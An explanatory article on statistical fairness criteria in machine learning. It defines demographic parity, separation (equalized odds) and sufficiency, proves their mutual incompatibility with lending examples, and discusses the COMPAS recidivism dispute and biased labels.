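# Separation as a fairness criterion: conditional independence given the true label, and how maximal correlation measures it

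## What does it mean for a prediction to be independent of a protected attribute?

Algorithmic fairness is the part of machine learning that deals with discrimination by predictive models, such as those that banks use to decide on loans and employers use to screen applicants. Much of the field consists of statistical criteria that relate a model's predictions to a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which predictions should not improperly depend. Researchers have proposed dozens of these criteria. According to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, they reduce to essentially three. Independence requires that predictions be statistically unrelated to the attribute. Separation requires this only among people who had the same actual outcome, and sufficiency requires that the outcome be unrelated to the attribute among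 people who received the same prediction. Independence is the simplest of the three, and the other two are variations on it.

### The prediction problem

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. For each applicant it has features, X: income, existing debts, late payments, and years in the current job. The true label, Y, is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, with Y = 1 for an applicant who repays and Y = 0 for one who defaults. Using X and Y from past borrowers, the lender fits a function that turns a new applicant's features into a score, R, which is higher when repayment seems more likely. It then picks a threshold t and approves everyone who scores above it, so the prediction, Ŷ, is 1 when R > t and 0 otherwise. Writers on credit risk often code default as Y = 1 instead, as *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier,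 2022) does, and a "positive" then means default. The protected attribute is A, whether or not the lender includes it among the features.

All five are random variables because each takes a value that depends on which applicant is drawn at random from the population. The three criteria depend only on how often the values of A, Y and R (or Ŷ) occur together. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such criteria "oblivious" because an auditor can check them without knowing what the features mean or how the model works.

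### Independence, overall and within strata

Two variables U and V are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. In symbols, U ⊥ V means that

P(U = u, V = v) = P(U = u) · P(V = v) for all values u and v.

They are conditionally independent given a third variable W when the same holds inside every stratum of W, that is, among all the cases that share one value of W. The notation is U ⊥ V | W, and it means that

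P(U = u, V = v | W = w) = P(U = u | W = w) · P(V = v | W = w) for all u, v and w.

For continuous variables the definitions use ranges, such as U ≤ u, in place of single values.

Shoe size and reading ability are dependent among primary school pupils, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among children of the same age, the link nearly disappears, so shoe size and reading ability are approximately independent given age.

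The reverse also happens. Suppose one car in ten has a flat battery, one in ten has an empty tank, the two faults are independent, and a car fails to start only when it has at least one of them. A mechanic who checks the fuel gauge learns nothing about the battery unless she also knows that the car won't start. In that case, if there is fuel in the tank, the battery must be flat, and if the tank is empty, the chance of a flat battery is one in ten, the same as among all cars.

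So neither property implies the other. A lender's scores can be independent of race among all applicants but depend on race among those who repay, or the reverse.

### Demographic parity

Applied to predictions, independence is the condition R ⊥ A. It goes by several names, of which demographic parity and statistical parity are the commonest, and *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) traces it back to work by Darlington in 1971. For a yes-or-no prediction it amounts to equal acceptance rates:

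P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for all groups a and b.

Under parity, a lender that approves 40% of applicants from one group must approve 40% from every other group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) points out that knowing a person's outcome then does not help predict whether they belong to the protected group.

Independence of the score R from the protected attribute A is a stronger condition than independence of a single decision. When R is independent of A, any threshold shared by all groups gives them equal acceptance rates. Neither equal rates at one threshold nor equal average scores guarantee equal rates at other thresholds. For example, if two groups have the same average score, the one whose scores are more spread out will have a larger share of its members at both extremes.

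Acceptance rates are rarely exactly equal across groups, so in practice people relax the requirement. One version lets the rates differ by at most a small amount ε. Another requires the lower rate to be at least some fraction of the higher. If that fraction is 0.8, a lender that approves 50% of one group must approve at least 40% of the other. This resembles the "80 percent rule" that comes up in American disputes over disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral harms one group more than another.

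### Why deleting the attribute does not achieve parity

Leaving A out of the data guarantees that a model's score is independent of A only if the remaining features are jointly independent of A. They seldom are, because most large datasets contain redundant encodings, which are features from which one can work out the protected attribute. Hardt and colleagues therefore dismiss leaving A out, known as "fairness through unawareness", as ineffective.

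Lending has a long history of discrimination by proxy. Redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods, discriminated against people by race using only their addresses. American law forbids consumer lenders to use race as an input to their models, but *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) describes a popular method that predicts a person's race from surname and location. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives names on résumés and browsing histories as examples of data that can reveal gender.

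Many features that each reveal little about a protected attribute can together reveal it almost completely. Suppose two groups are of equal size and the average of a normally distributed feature differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation. Guessing a person's group from this feature alone succeeds about 54% of the time. With 100 such features, independent of one another within each group, the best guess is right about 84% of the time, and with 400, about 98%. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had only a small correlation with being female but were one entry among many in a browsing history. A model can learn to reconstruct the attribute without being instructed to. If A helps to predict Y in the training data and the features encode A, using the encoding reduces the model's errors, so training will lead the model to use it.

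Demographic parity avoids the problem by constraining the output. Any feature may carry information about A as long as the score carries none. Dwork and colleagues are otherwise critical of parity, but they credit it with neutralising redundant encodings. The drawback is that checking for parity requires A or a good estimate of it.

### Attributes that do not come in groups

Comparing acceptance rates by group requires groups, and attributes like age and income don't come in groups. Even race is often given as a number. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2025), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, note that social scientists commonly work with the percentage of a community's residents who belong to a given race. Machine learning researchers usually divide such numbers into groups. For instance, *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*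 (2019) used a dataset of American communities and split the percentages of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic residents each at its median. This treats a community just above the median for Black residents the same as one where nearly everybody is Black.

The choice of age cutoff is largely arbitrary, but it changes who counts as protected, as a widely used dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants shows. AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, by default treats applicants over 25 as privileged and everyone else as unprivileged. *FairContrast* (2025) also divides the applicants at 25, because earlier work found that this split had the highest potential for discriminatory impact. The 2019 work on label bias divides them at 30. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) protects those under 25 or over 60. A 27-year-old is therefore privileged in AIF360, in the younger group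 in the 2019 work, and unprotected in the 2021 paper. A 65-year-old is protected only in the 2021 paper.

Cutting a continuous attribute into groups also hides differences within each group. Suppose a lender approves 30% of applicants in their twenties, 70% of those in their thirties and 50% of everyone older. If the twenties and thirties are equally numerous, comparing applicants under 40 with those 40 and older shows parity, at 50% each. A model trained to satisfy parity at one cut can still produce this pattern. *Fair Forests* (2017) warns that a decision tree held to a single split at age 25 can still discriminate between nearby ages, such as 21 to 24 or 26 to 30. However, the random forests in its experiments did about as well with two age groups as with age left as a number.

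Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair Bubble Sort* that turning ages into categories also loses their order, so the data no longer show that people in their thirties fall between those in their twenties and those in their forties. They compared a ranking method that uses the raw attribute with methods that first divide it into two to ten groups. On all four of their real datasets, the grouped methods had to depart much further from the original ranking to reach similar fairness. The comparison somewhat favours their own method because they scored fairness on the raw attribute, which the grouped methods did not use, though raw age is also what a fairness requirement about age concerns.

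Dividing a continuous attribute such as skin tone into groups can show who is worse off, which a single number for its dependence with the scores does not. This usually matters under laws against discrimination. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to single-number measures in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, and propose using the data to choose the cuts so that the groups differ as much as possible in how the model treats them. Groups are therefore useful for locating a disparity, but equality between a handful of them is not the same as independence.

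Making every age its own group does not work either. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025) observe in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* that with a truly continuous attribute, the data contain at most one person for each value. There are then no rates to compare. An analyst can instead pool people of similar age and measure how far the average score at each age is from the overall average, but this again compares only averages. Checking independence requires a measure of dependence between A and R that works directly on their values.

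The best-known measure of dependence is the Pearson correlation, the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two follow a straight line, so it can be zero even when they are strongly dependent. For example, if ages are spread evenly around 45, and scores peak at 45 and fall off equally on both sides, the correlation between age and score is zero even though age completely determines the score. Mutual information, in contrast, is zero exactly when A and R are independent. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, I(A; R) = H(A) + H(R) − H(A, R), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. But it is hard to estimate from a sample of continuous values. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*,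 proposed using maximal correlation instead, which is the largest correlation obtainable between any function of one variable and any function of the other.

### What parity leaves out

Demographic parity takes no account of who repays. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to this, one of which concerns groups with different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. If 80% of one group would repay and 60% of another, a lender with perfect foresight would approve 80% and 60%, which parity forbids. To equalise the rates, the lender must refuse people who would have repaid, lend to people who will default, or both. Defenders of parity can answer with a moral position that can't be refuted with statistics, which is that all groups have an equal claim to credit, whatever the records show.

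The other objection applies even when base rates are equal, and it should trouble parity's defenders too. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants, 700 of whom would repay, and a lender approves 500 from each. The lender reviews the first group's applications carefully, and 475 of the 500 repay, but it picks from the second group at random, and 350 repay. Parity holds because the acceptance rates are identical. Yet the default rate is 5% in the first group and 30% in the second, so anyone who looks at the records later is likely to conclude that the second group is a bad risk.

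Dwork and colleagues, who first made this argument, call it a self-fulfilling prophecy and imagine a firm that does it on purpose to justify future discrimination. They also mention a milder version in hiring, where firms that face audits interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. The same problem can arise without malice when a lender has dealt mostly with the first group and so has more data on it, because a model trained on those data may be more accurate for that group.

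Besides the damage to reputation, the lender rejects 225 people in the first group who would have repaid and 350 in the second, half of that group's good borrowers. Demographic parity does not capture this difference because its definition does not include Y.

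## What does separation require, and how does it differ from independence and sufficiency?

The lender that reviewed one group carefully and picked from the other at random approved 68% of applicants who would repay in the first group and 50% in the second. Among applicants who would default, it approved 8% in the first group and 50% in the second. Separation forbids both gaps because it requires the groups to have equal approval rates among applicants who would repay and among those who would default.

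### Separation and equalized odds

A score R satisfies separation if it is independent of the protected attribute A given the true label Y:

R ⊥ A | Y.

Separation amounts to demographic parity within every label stratum, which is the set of all people who share one value of the true label. Scores may still differ between groups overall if the difference comes entirely from the label. If one group repays more often than another, its average score may be higher, but its repayers must have the same score distribution as the other group's repayers, and its defaulters the same as the other group's defaulters.

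When Y and the prediction Ŷ are both binary, there are only two label strata. Within each, a yes-or-no prediction is independent of A exactly when the share of people approved is the same in every group. Separation therefore comes down to two equations, which must hold for all groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The probability in the first equation is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of repayers whom the lender approves. The probability in the second is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of defaulters whom the lender approves. Hardt and colleagues coined "equalized odds" for separation in general, but here it refers only to this binary case.

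Equalized odds is stricter than equal accuracy. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two men and two women, where one person of each sex would repay a loan. A model that approves both men and rejects both women is 50% accurate for each sex, but its true and false positive rates are both 100% for men and zero for women.

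A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates, because it approves every repayer and no defaulter in every group. Hardt and colleagues count this among the main advantages of their criterion over demographic parity. A lender that approves everyone or decides by lottery also satisfies equalized odds, so satisfying it is not evidence that a model predicts well.

If a score satisfies separation, so does every decision based on that score alone, and the same holds for independence. However, equalized odds at one threshold does not establish that the score satisfies separation.

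Under the general definition, A can be any kind of variable. If A is age, equalized odds means that the chance of approval is the same at every age among repayers, and the same at every age among defaulters.

### Equal opportunity

Often one value of the label is favourable, such as repaying a loan or succeeding in a job. For such cases, Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity, a weaker criterion that keeps only the first of the two equations. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan, the true positive rate, in every group. The share of repayers whom the lender turns away is one minus this rate, so it is also equal across groups.

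Equal opportunity places no condition on how a lender treats defaulters. A lender that approves 80% of repayers in both groups satisfies it even if it approves 20% of defaulters in one group and 60% in the other. The criterion also depends on which outcome counts as positive. In credit data that code default as Y = 1, equal approval rates for repayers mean equal false positive rates, a condition that some writers call predictive equality.

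### Labels with more than two values

Hospitals sort patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases, and banks sort borrowers into several tiers. For labels like these, separation requires that

P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = b)

for every true label j, every predicted label k and all groups a and b. Every kind of mistake must be equally common in all groups, and not only mistakes in total. Grazioso and colleagues use the name diagonal equality for a weaker condition that compares only the share of correct predictions for each label. A triage model that recognises 80% of emergencies in both groups can meet that condition while it classes the emergencies it misses as urgent in one group and as routine in the other.

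Analysts often simplify the problem by merging labels until two are left, which can hide violations of separation. Grazioso and colleagues divided people in Adult, a standard US census dataset, into three classes (low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income) and trained a random forest on the data. Across all combinations of true and predicted class, the largest gap between men and women was 33 percentage points. When they merged the last two classes, the largest gap in the same model's predictions was 9 points.

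### Sufficiency and calibration by group

Sufficiency exchanges the roles of the score and the label:

Y ⊥ A | R.

Sufficiency requires that, among people with the same score, the share who repay is the same in every group. Once a lender knows the score, knowing an applicant's race does not improve its forecast. For a binary prediction, both the positive predictive value (PPV) and the negative predictive value (NPV) must be equal across groups. PPV, also called precision, is the share of approved applicants who repay, and NPV is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted.

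Grazioso and colleagues associate separation with the perspective of the person being judged and sufficiency with that of the decision maker. A reliable borrower cares about how likely the bank is to reject her. The bank does not yet know who is reliable, so it cares about how many of the people it approves will repay.

Sufficiency is closely related to calibration. A score between 0 and 1 is calibrated if, among people with score r, a share r have a positive label. It is calibrated by group if this holds within each group:

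P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for all scores r and groups a.

Calibration by group implies sufficiency, since the probability does not depend on the group a. Conversely, *Classification* shows that any score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated by group just by replacing its values. Suppose 70% of applicants with a credit score of 600 repay in every group. Replacing 600 with 0.7, and every other score with its own repayment rate, gives a score that is calibrated by group. Calibration in the population as a whole is a weaker condition because errors in different groups can cancel out.

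If a score satisfies separation, so do decisions based only on that score, but the same may not be true of sufficiency. For example, a lender might use a score that is calibrated by group and approve applicants who all score either 0.6 or 0.9. If half of those approved from one group score 0.9, then 75% of that group's borrowers repay. If only one in ten of those approved from another group scores 0.9, 63% repay, so the approvals have unequal precision even though the score is calibrated.

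Calibration by group also doesn't guarantee that a lender considers anything about applicants besides their group. If 60% of one group repay their loans and 30% of another do, a score of 0.6 for everyone in the first group and 0.3 for everyone in the second is calibrated by group.

### Three predictors for the same applicants

Suppose two groups, a and b, have 1,200 loan applicants each. In group a, 720 would repay and 480 would default, a base rate of 60%. In group b, 360 would repay and 840 would default, a base rate of 30%. The table compares three predictors, S, P and C, for these applicants.

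| | S, group a | S, group b | P, group a | P, group b | C, group a | C, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 576 of 720 | 288 of 360 | 504 of 720 | 324 of 360 | 640 of 720 | 160 of 360 |
| Defaulters approved | 96 of 480 | 168 of 840 | 60 of 480 | 240 of 840 | 160 of 480 | 40 of 840 |
| Acceptance rate | 56% | 38% | 47% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 89% | 44% |
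| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 13% | 29% | 33% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 86% | 63% | 89% | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| Negative predictive value | 73% | 90% | 66% | 94% | 80% | 80% |

Predictor S satisfies separation, P satisfies demographic parity and C satisfies sufficiency. Each violates the other two criteria. Comparing accuracy across groups would not reveal these violations, because each predictor is equally accurate in both groups. S and C classify 80% of applicants correctly, and P classifies about 77% correctly.

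A reliable borrower in group b has a 90% chance of a loan under P, 80% under S and 44% under C. The order of preference is reversed for the lender, because 43% of its loans in group b go bad under P, 37% under S and 20% under C.

The acceptance rates differ by 18 percentage points under S and by 50 under C, while the base rates differ by 30. Separation made the gap in acceptance rates smaller than the gap in repayment, and sufficiency made it larger. This pattern is not specific to these numbers, and the psychometricians who first studied these criteria found a version of it.

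### Forerunners in educational testing

In the 1960s and 1970s, American researchers debated what makes an educational or employment test fair to different groups. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, examined the Scholastic Aptitude Test for bias between Black and White students at three integrated colleges. She called a test biased if predictions based on it were consistently too low or too high for members of a subgroup. A test passes if group membership adds nothing to a linear prediction of the outcome from the score, which makes her criterion a forerunner of sufficiency.

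Robert Thorndike proposed an alternative in 1971. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), a history of the debate, he wanted every group to have the same ratio of people selected to people who would succeed. None of the three predictors in the table meets this standard. For example, S approves 93 applicants for every 100 repayers in group a and 127 for every 100 in group b.

Richard Darlington restated the competing criteria in the same year as conditions on correlations. Write ρ(A, Y) for the correlation between group and outcome, ρ(R, Y) for that between score and outcome, and ρ(A, R) for that between group and score. Cleary's criterion then becomes

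ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y) / ρ(R, Y).

The linear counterpart of separation is that group and score have no correlation left once the outcome is held fixed, which gives

ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y) · ρ(R, Y).

Thorndike's criterion, ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y), lies between Cleary's criterion and separation, while independence requires ρ(A, R) = 0. Suppose the outcome has a correlation of 0.3 with the group and 0.6 with the score. The "fair" correlation between group and score is then 0.5 under Cleary's criterion, 0.3 under Thorndike's, 0.18 under separation and 0 under independence. *Classification* credits Darlington with a visual argument that his four criteria conflict except in degenerate cases. The formulas identify these cases, since Cleary's value and the separation value are equal only if the score predicts the outcome perfectly or the group is unrelated to the outcome.

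Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, counted four models of fair selection, those of Cleary, Cole, Thorndike and Darlington. Nancy Cole's model required that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group, which is now called equal opportunity. A 1978 report by Mary Lewis for the Federal Aviation Administration, which *Classification* also mentions, reviewed a criterion of equal true and false positive rates. The idea of equalized odds therefore predates the 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. They added a definition in terms of conditional independence, which covers relationships that correlations miss, and a method for adjusting an existing predictor to satisfy it.

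### Why independence and separation conflict

The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds follows from one line of arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate. If equalized odds holds, all groups have the same TPR and FPR, and a group's acceptance rate is

p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR.

Subtracting this expression for group b from the one for group a gives

difference in acceptance rates = (p for a − p for b) · (TPR − FPR).

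For predictor S this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the 18 points in the table. Demographic parity requires the product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal, or TPR = FPR and the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves the result this way and illustrates it with a hypothetical bank. Its mortgage applicants include 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. A predictor that approves 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups satisfies parity and equalized odds, but so would approving 30% of applicants at random. A better predictor that approves 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups still satisfies equalized odds, but it breaks parity because it accepts 43% of the experienced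 workers and 34% of the young. The bank can restore parity at 30% and still approve 70% of repayers in both groups, but only by violating equalized odds, since it must approve 10% of experienced defaulters and 26% of young ones.

The conflict is easier to see on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, where each group is a point. Under parity at an acceptance rate q, a group with base rate p must lie on the straight line of slope −(1 − p)/p through the point where both rates equal q. Lines for different base rates meet only at that point. Equalized odds requires the groups to share a point, so groups with different base rates can satisfy both criteria only at this one, which is the lottery's.

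The same argument applies to a score, one threshold at a time. Independence and separation therefore cannot both hold if the label is binary, A and Y are dependent, and R and Y are dependent. The groups a and b can be any two values of A with different base rates, including two ages.

### Why independence and sufficiency conflict

For independence and sufficiency, it is enough to assume that A and Y are dependent. The label may have any number of values, and it makes no difference how well the score predicts it. For a score with separate values r, the share of group a with label y is

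P(Y = y | A = a) = Σ P(Y = y | R = r, A = a) · P(R = r | A = a),

where the sum runs over all values r. Under sufficiency, the first factor is the same in every group. Under independence, the second factor is too. The whole sum is then the same in every group, so A and Y are independent, contrary to the assumption.

A perfect predictor is no exception. It satisfies sufficiency, but its predictions are the labels themselves, and these depend on the group.

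### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

Sufficiency also ties the acceptance rates to the base rates. A group's repayers consist of those whom the lender approved and those whom it rejected. If q is the group's acceptance rate, then

p = q · PPV + (1 − q) · (1 − NPV).

When both predictive values are equal across groups, subtracting gives

difference in base rates = (q for a − q for b) · (PPV + NPV − 1).

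For predictor C this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The last factor lies between −1 and 1, so under sufficiency the acceptance rates differ by at least as much as the base rates. Under equalized odds the acceptance rates differ by at most as much as the base rates, because TPR − FPR also lies between −1 and 1. If the base rates are unequal and both criteria hold, the two gaps must be the same size, so TPR − FPR is either 1 or −1 and the predictor is always right or always wrong.

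A binary predictor that is always wrong satisfies both separation and sufficiency, because reversing its answers gives the true labels. *Classification* overlooks this case when it states that no binary classifier with a nonzero false positive rate can satisfy both criteria if base rates differ.

Bayes' rule explains why equal error rates make approvals less reliable in the group with the lower base rate. In both groups, predictor S approves repayers four times as often as defaulters, so an approval multiplies the odds of repayment by four. In group a, the odds rise from 3 to 2 to 6 to 1, which is an 86% chance of repayment. In group b, they rise from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, which is a 63% chance.

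Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove the conflict for scores with any number of values, again for a binary label and groups that contain both repayers and defaulters. Replace each score by the share of people with that score who repay, and call the result T. Under sufficiency, T is calibrated by group, so its average in each group is the base rate p. Under separation, T has the same average among repayers in both groups, m₁, and the same average among defaulters, m₀. Hence in each group

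p = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀.

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's and dividing by the difference in base rates gives m₁ − m₀ = 1. Since T lies between 0 and 1, it must equal 1 for every repayer and 0 for every defaulter, so the score determines the label.

The proof uses only averages, so it doesn't require full separation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had published this stronger result for calibrated scores during a dispute about the risk scores that American courts use. They showed that if base rates differ between groups, a score that is calibrated by group and has the same average across groups for each true label must be perfect.

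Labels with more than two values need a different assumption. *Classification* assumes that every combination of group, score and label occurs with positive probability. Grazioso and colleagues need much less: some group whose label distribution differs from the population's must sometimes receive a prediction j that people with every label sometimes receive. Under separation, Bayes' rule gives the share of that group's members with prediction j whose label is k as

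P(Ŷ = j | Y = k) · P(Y = k | A = a) / P(Ŷ = j | A = a).

The share in the whole population is the same expression without A. Sufficiency makes the two expressions equal, so the group's share of each label is a fixed multiple of the population's share. Both sets of shares add up to one, so the multiple is one and the group has the same label distribution as the population. This contradicts the assumption that the two distributions differ.

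### The best possible score generally violates separation

The most accurate score a lender can compute from features X is the probability of repayment given those features, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). *Classification* notes that this score is calibrated in every group that the features identify. Among members of such a group who score 0.7, every combination of features has a 70% repayment rate, so 70% of these members repay. This means the score satisfies sufficiency, so it must violate separation if base rates differ between groups and repayment is not perfectly predictable.

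Predictor C shows how this happens. Suppose the lender knows only whether an applicant's credit history is strong or weak, and that in both groups 80% of those with strong histories repay and 20% of those with weak ones do. In group a, 800 of the 1,200 applicants have strong histories, and in group b, 200 do. Approving everyone with a strong history and no one else produces the figures for C in the table. Learning an applicant's group would not help the lender predict repayment, because the repayment rate depends only on the history. But 200 of the 360 repayers in group b have weak histories, against only 80 of the 720 in group a, so a lender that makes the best use of credit histories rejects a larger share of the repayers in group b.

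Models trained without any fairness requirement tend to approach the best score, so they often come close to sufficiency. *Classification* reports that a random forest trained to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida was almost perfectly calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups and for men and women. Sufficiency is therefore a weak requirement in practice, since imposing it would change few existing models. This result depends on the model being able to detect group membership. If two groups have similar features but repay loans at different rates, the same score will correspond to a different repayment rate in each group.

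Credit scores show the same pattern. *Classification* examines US Federal Reserve data on the scores and later repayment of 174,047 people. At a given score, repayment rates were fairly similar across racial groups. But if a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns, the true positive rate at the most profitable thresholds was twice as high for Asian borrowers as for Black borrowers.

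Separation and sufficiency conflict only when both are applied to the same variable. A lender can keep a score that is calibrated by group and still make decisions that satisfy equalized odds, usually by setting different thresholds for different groups and randomizing some decisions.

### Exceptions when the label has three values

The conflict between independence and separation can disappear if the label has more than two values. Suppose borrowers either default, repay late or repay on time, and that a lender approves 20%, 50% and 80% of them respectively, whatever their group. Separation holds by construction. In group a the shares of the three labels are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and in group b they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The acceptance rates are

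group a: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.5

group b: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.5

so demographic parity holds as well. The groups repay differently and the predictor is informative, but group a's extra defaulters lower its acceptance rate by exactly as much as its extra punctual payers raise it. With a binary label nothing can cancel in this way, because a group with more defaulters necessarily has fewer repayers. *Classification* credits the discovery of a three-valued counterexample to Shira Mitchell and Jackie Shadlen.

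Grazioso and colleagues give the general condition. Independence and separation hold together exactly when a sum over the labels is zero for every group and every possible prediction. Each term in the sum is the difference between a label's share in the group and its share in the population, multiplied by the probability of the prediction given that label. They consider this very unlikely to occur without deliberate intervention, since the differences come from the population and the probabilities from the model. With three labels and a yes-or-no prediction, a third group generally adds a second equation, and then only a predictor that says yes with the same probability for every label satisfies both.

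The exception also depends on how the lender records the outcome. If it merges default and late repayment into a single label, the approval rate for people who did not repay on time is 37% in group a and 47% in group b, so the same decisions no longer satisfy separation. This follows from the theorem for binary labels, because 30% of group a and 10% of group b repay on time, while the overall approval rates are still equal.

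Separation and sufficiency can also hold together for an imperfect predictor of a three-valued label. Suppose a model gives one prediction to all borrowers who repay on time and another to all late payers and defaulters. Separation holds because the prediction depends only on the label. If each group has as many late payers as defaulters, sufficiency holds too, even when one group has many more borrowers who repay on time. The proof for more than two labels does not apply because neither prediction covers people with all three labels.

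## When is separation a reasonable demand?

When base rates differ and outcomes are hard to predict, a lender or a court that wants separation has to give up both demographic parity and sufficiency. The case for separation starts from the idea, described in *Classification*, that people with the same true label have an equal claim to acceptance. In lending the label stands for merit, since people who would repay have an equal claim to a loan, whatever their race. In medicine it stands for need, since people with the same disease have an equal claim to treatment.

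The other argument for separation is that errors harm people. A lender may refuse a reliable borrower, and a court may jail a harmless defendant. Error rates by group show who is harmed, and supporters of separation worry that the harm falls most heavily on already disadvantaged groups. They also argue that publishing these rates gives decision makers a reason to collect better data on the groups for which a model works badly.

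### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. A dispute about its fairness began in 2016, when the American news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their later arrest records. The analysis counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and the true label was whether the defendant was arrested again within two years, so "positive" here means the bad outcome.

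| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk score | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
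| Negative predictive value | 990 of 1,522 (65%) | 1,139 of 1,600 (71%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk score.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge that the company's program, COMPAS, was racially biased. It defended the program by citing predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both races (63% and 59%). In a passage that ProPublica quotes, the company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica answered that the program looks different to the defendants it misclassifies. It also pointed out that COMPAS gave higher-risk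 scores to more Black defendants than went on to reoffend, and to fewer White defendants than did. Predictors that come close to sufficiency typically exaggerate differences in base rates in this way.

The two sides used different denominators, which are easy to confuse. ProPublica itself confused them in its answer when it described 45% and 23% as the shares of "higher risk defendants" whom COMPAS misclassified. The actual shares are 37% for Black defendants and 41% for White defendants, so by this measure the error rate is higher for White defendants.

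Error rates changed less than predictive values when the COMPAS data were corrected. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake with the cutoff for screening dates had left too many reoffenders in the dataset. Correcting it lowers the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Predictive values depend on that rate, so if the overall error rates stay as published, the positive predictive value falls from 61% to about 52%. The error rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same true label.

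### When the label records discrimination

Arrest is a poor record of offending if police watch some people more closely than others. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 400 who commit a new crime, and police arrest half of the offenders in group a and three quarters of those in group b. A program that predicts arrests perfectly flags 200 people in group a and 300 in group b. It satisfies separation when arrest is the label, because it makes no errors. But if the label is offending, the program's true positive rate is 50% in group a and 75% in group b, so it violates separation. An audit that uses arrest as the label would therefore fail to detect the discrimination that the program reproduces from policing.

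Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, reject separation for this reason. They define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and they consider an outcome unfair if a bias contributes to it at any point on the causal path. In one of their examples, racial bias affects who has a job, and employment affects income. A model that uses income to predict who has a job satisfies separation, because race affects income only through employment. Its predictions still reproduce the bias in hiring. Correcting for that bias would require different error rates for different races.

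*Classification* accepts that satisfying separation does no good when the label is inadequate, but argues that this is a problem for all supervised learning. A model trained on a bad label is a bad model by any standard, and if people can't agree on a better label, they may have to stop using a label at all. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects separation but would still train a model to predict arrests. It also means that separation can't show that a model is fair while the label is in doubt.

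Sufficiency has the same weakness. Demographic parity avoids it because it doesn't use the label. It would show the gap between 200 and 300 in the example, but it would show the same gap if group b really did commit more crimes. Another option is to look for a label that leaves the police less discretion. ProPublica repeated its analysis for violent crime, where police arguably have less discretion, and found that COMPAS was again about twice as likely to misclassify Black defendants as higher risk.

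### Accurate scores with unequal errors

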